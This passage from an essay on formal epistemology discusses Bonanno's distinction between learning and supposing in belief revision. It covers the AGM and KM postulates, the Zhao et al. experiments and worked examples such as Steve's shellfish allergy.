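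The follow-up paper adds an example from Stalnaker. You believe that Private Jones is a coward, that General Smith judges character better than you do, and that the general sends only brave men into battle. You therefore believe that Jones will not go into battle, and that he would run away if he did. But if you learn that the general has sent him, you will probably trust the general's judgement and stop believing that Jones is a coward.

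Isaac Levi had already defended the suppositional reading in *For the Sake of the Argument* (1996). He argued that you need a justification to give up a belief, but not to set it aside in order to suppose that it is false. Levi concluded that AGM is a theory of reasoning for the sake of argument, "not … an account of the logic of belief change". *Hypothetical revision and matter-of-fact supposition* reports a related view from probability theory, that making the smallest possible change is characteristic of supposing and not of learning. Minimal change is also the guiding idea of AGM.

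Not everyone who draws the distinction agrees with Levi about which kind of change AGM describes. Rott (1999), in *Coherence and Conservatism in the Dynamics of Belief*, calls merely suppositional change "essentially different" from genuine change due to new information. Bonanno also quotes Krister Segerberg, who separates actual revision from the hypothetical kind that occurs when people in a debate accept a claim for the sake of argument. But Segerberg thinks that ordinary theories of belief change are unsuited to the hypothetical kind, which is nearly the opposite of Levi's view. Stalnaker describes an input as something the subject takes himself to have come to know.

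### The Success postulate

Postulate (K∗2), which requires the agent to believe the input, looks reckless as a rule for handling information. Bonanno quotes Cross and Thomason, who call such an agent capricious because it trusts each new input completely and then treats it as no more secure than any other belief. This objection does not apply to supposing, where (K∗2) is the trivial "if φ, then φ" of the Kripke-Lewis frames and the agent can reasonably drop a supposition once the argument is over.

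This does not settle which reading is right, because Bonanno keeps the same postulate for learning. When an agent learns φ, the input is reliable information, so the agent should believe it. The theory then applies only after the agent has decided to trust the report, and the critics' question of when to trust a report belongs to another theory.

### An experiment on learning and supposing

Bonanno cites psychological evidence that people treat learning a fact differently from supposing it. *Updating* (Zhao, Crupi and colleagues, 2012) reports three experiments with Princeton undergraduates, 40 in each of the first two and 60 in the third.

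In the first two experiments, participants briefly saw a deck of 20 cards. Each card had a dog or a duck on one half and a green or yellow square on the other. The participant shuffled the deck and drew a card face down. In the learning group, the experimenter uncovered one half, for example a green square, and asked for the probability that the other half showed a dog. In the supposing group, the card stayed face down, and the experimenter asked for the probability of a dog supposing that the square was green. Each participant answered questions about five decks, and each member of the supposing group was paired with a member of the learning group and got the same questions.

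The third experiment was about the 1992 US presidential election. Participants estimated the probability that Bill Clinton had won one swing state given that he had won another, or had lost one given that he had lost another. The learning group watched the experimenter look up the first result on a website, while the supposing group only supposed it. A control group estimated the second result without hearing about the first. Each group in all three experiments had 20 members.

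| Measure | Learning | Supposing |
|---|---|---|
| Cards, first experiment: average error | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Cards, second experiment: average error | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Election: average estimate | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Election: average penalty for inaccuracy | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The error for the cards is the distance from the true proportion in the deck. The penalty in the last row is the squared distance from 1 if the event happened and from 0 if it did not, so someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

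Zhao and colleagues conclude that supposing something seems to affect people's estimates less than learning it. The election experiment supports this most directly, because the supposing group's average estimate was close to the control group's 0.51. In the card experiment, the learning and supposing groups gave almost the same average estimates, but the supposing group was less accurate.

We can conclude little from these results about how people should reason. The correct answer for both groups was the proportion of dogs among the green cards. The supposing group was less accurate, perhaps because, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, people find it hard to imagine what they would think if they really believed the supposition. To show that supposing and learning have different norms, we would need a case where the two answers differ and both are right, as the Louis example is supposed to be.

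### "If it is so" and "if it were so"

A different explanation of the Louis example is that there are two kinds of supposition. Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022), in *Four Approaches to Supposition*, distinguish them by grammatical mood, though they admit that the match is imperfect. If we suppose in the indicative that Oswald *didn't* shoot Kennedy, we conclude that someone else did, as we would if we learned it. If we suppose in the subjunctive that Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, we conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed.

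Eva and colleagues propose AGM revision as the theory of indicative supposition and KM update as the theory of subjunctive supposition, though they acknowledge that KM update is not usually read this way. For probabilities, they pair indicative supposition with conditionalization, which eliminates the worlds where the supposition is false and rescales the probabilities of the rest. They pair subjunctive supposition with imaging, which moves the probability of each world where the supposition is false to the closest world where it is true.

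Suppose the agent outside the two rooms gives probability ½ each to w2 (both lights on) and w3 (both off), and the input is b. Conditionalization gives w2 all the probability, as in the photograph case. Imaging leaves w2 with ½ and moves the other ½ from w3 to w4 (only B's light on), as in the robot case.

To compare these rules with the postulates, Eva and colleagues assume that an agent believes whatever has a probability of at least t, for some threshold t above ½. They find that the pairs fit together under certain conditions:

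- Conditionalization satisfies all the AGM postulates if the agent's beliefs are consistent and closed under consequence, both before and after the supposition, and t is at most about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio.
- Imaging satisfies all the KM postulates at any threshold if the beliefs are also closed under the logic of Stalnaker's conditionals.

No such conditions make conditionalization fit the update postulates or imaging fit the revision postulates. Conditionalization can still violate (U8), and imaging can still violate (K∗4). In the lights example, imaging violates (K∗4) because the agent stops believing that the lights match.

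On this view, Bonanno's examples contrast two kinds of supposition. "If Louis had been there, he would have left early" is subjunctive. "If Louis was there, I've misjudged him" is indicative, and we might draw the same conclusion about him on learning that he was there. Levi's point that suppositions need no explanation seems to hold mainly for the subjunctive, because an indicative supposition, such as "suppose Louis really was there last night", can lead us to ask why he went.

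Stalnaker interprets the Private Jones example in much the same way. He takes the first conditional to be causal, describing what Jones is disposed to do, and the second to be epistemic, describing how you would revise your beliefs. Bonanno replies that both are epistemic because both relate to your beliefs. But anyone who sincerely asserts a causal conditional also believes it, so Bonanno's point does not show that the two are of the same kind.

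### Whether learning violates the postulates

The Louis example violates none of the AGM postulates. You believed that Louis was absent, so (K∗3) and (K∗4) do not constrain what you conclude when you learn that he attended. Among the worlds where he attended, one ranking puts first those where he was sociophobic and left early, while another puts first those where he was not sociophobic. Both rankings produce AGM revisions. At most, the example shows that supposing and learning may require different rankings, and the same is true of the Private Jones example.

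What you should conclude about Louis also depends on exactly what you learn. Hearing that the head of department dragged him to the party for ten minutes gives you no reason to change your opinion of him, but hearing that he was dancing there at midnight does. Both reports imply that he was at the party, and revision can handle them if the input is the whole report. The basement light was similar, because seeing that it is on tells the agent where she is. Friedman and Halpern argue in *Belief Revision: A Critique* that any discussion of belief revision needs an explicit ontology, and the Louis example illustrates why.

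A second example raises a stronger objection. Your neighbour served only shrimp and lobster at a party that your friend Steve attended. You believe, "though not strongly", that Steve is allergic to shellfish, and you don't know whether he ate. You therefore believe that if he ate, he got sick. By (K∗4), if you learn that he ate, you should conclude that he got sick. Bonanno points out that you might instead stop believing that he is allergic. In a variant where you also don't know whether Steve went to the party, learning that he went and ate raises the same problem for (K∗8).

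Adding how you learned the fact would help in some versions of this story, for example if you saw Steve eat a whole lobster without hesitating. But the problem can arise even if you learn only that he ate. Imagine 100 guests about whom you know exactly what you know about Steve, divided as follows:

| | Ate | Did not eat |
|---|---|---|
| Allergic | 21 | 62 |
| Not allergic | 15 | 2 |

Suppose you believe whatever has a probability of at least 80%. You believe that Steve is allergic (83%), and everything else you believe follows from that. You have no opinion about whether he ate (36%). Among the guests who ate, only 21 of 36 (58%) are allergic, so learning that Steve ate makes you give up your belief that he is allergic, even though that belief is compatible with his having eaten.

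This does violate (K∗4), but it does not distinguish learning from supposing, because the calculation is the same if you suppose, in the indicative, that Steve ate. Bonanno says that on this supposition you would still conclude that Steve got sick, but he derives this from (K∗3) and (K∗4), the postulates in question. The violation occurs because you can believe something without being certain of it. If belief required certainty, conditionalization would satisfy every AGM postulate, and a belief held "not strongly" would not count as a belief.

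Bonanno also rejects (K∗3) and (K∗7) for learning, but Eva and colleagues prove that beliefs formed by conditionalization always satisfy both. You violate (K∗3) only if you gain a belief that your old beliefs and the input together do not imply, such as that Steve had taken an antihistamine, so giving up the belief in the allergy does not violate it.

To represent learning, Bonanno adds a second function g to the frames. If the agent is in state s and learns that event E holds, it moves to the state g(s, E) and has the beliefs it has there. Writing K ⊙ φ for these new beliefs, Bonanno keeps the counterparts of (K∗1), (K∗2), (K∗5) and (K∗6), and replaces the other postulates with three weaker ones:

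- (K⊙3) If φ ∈ K, then K ⊙ φ = K.
- (K⊙4) If ¬φ ∉ K and ψ ∈ K + φ, then ¬ψ ∉ K ⊙ φ.
- (K⊙7) Whatever belongs to both K ⊙ φ and K ⊙ ψ also belongs to K ⊙ (φ ∨ ψ).

Bonanno says that on learning that Steve ate, you might even come to believe that he did *not* get sick. (K⊙4) excludes this, because your old beliefs and the input together imply that he got sick. The postulate seems right here, at least for an agent who conditionalizes and whose beliefs are closed under consequence. Such an agent gives every world it has not ruled out a probability above 1 − t, and learning something true in that world cannot lower this probability.

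For a consistent K, every AGM revision and every KM update satisfies all the new postulates. The postulates therefore allow the agent who sees the photograph either to conclude that both lights are on or to have no opinion about A's light, as after the robot's visit. The function g gives one result for each state and event, so it cannot represent both responses from the same state if the event is only that B's light is on. The event would have to include the photograph or the robot.

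(K⊙7) has a similar problem. If a friend tells you that Steve ate shrimp, you may infer that the friend saw his plate, and you may infer the same if the friend says it was lobster. But if the friend says it was one or the other, you will probably infer that the friend did not get a good look. Under (K⊙7), you must still believe that the friend saw the plate. This does not follow if the input is that the friend said it, because "the friend said it was shrimp or lobster" is not the disjunction of "the friend said it was shrimp" and "the friend said it was lobster".
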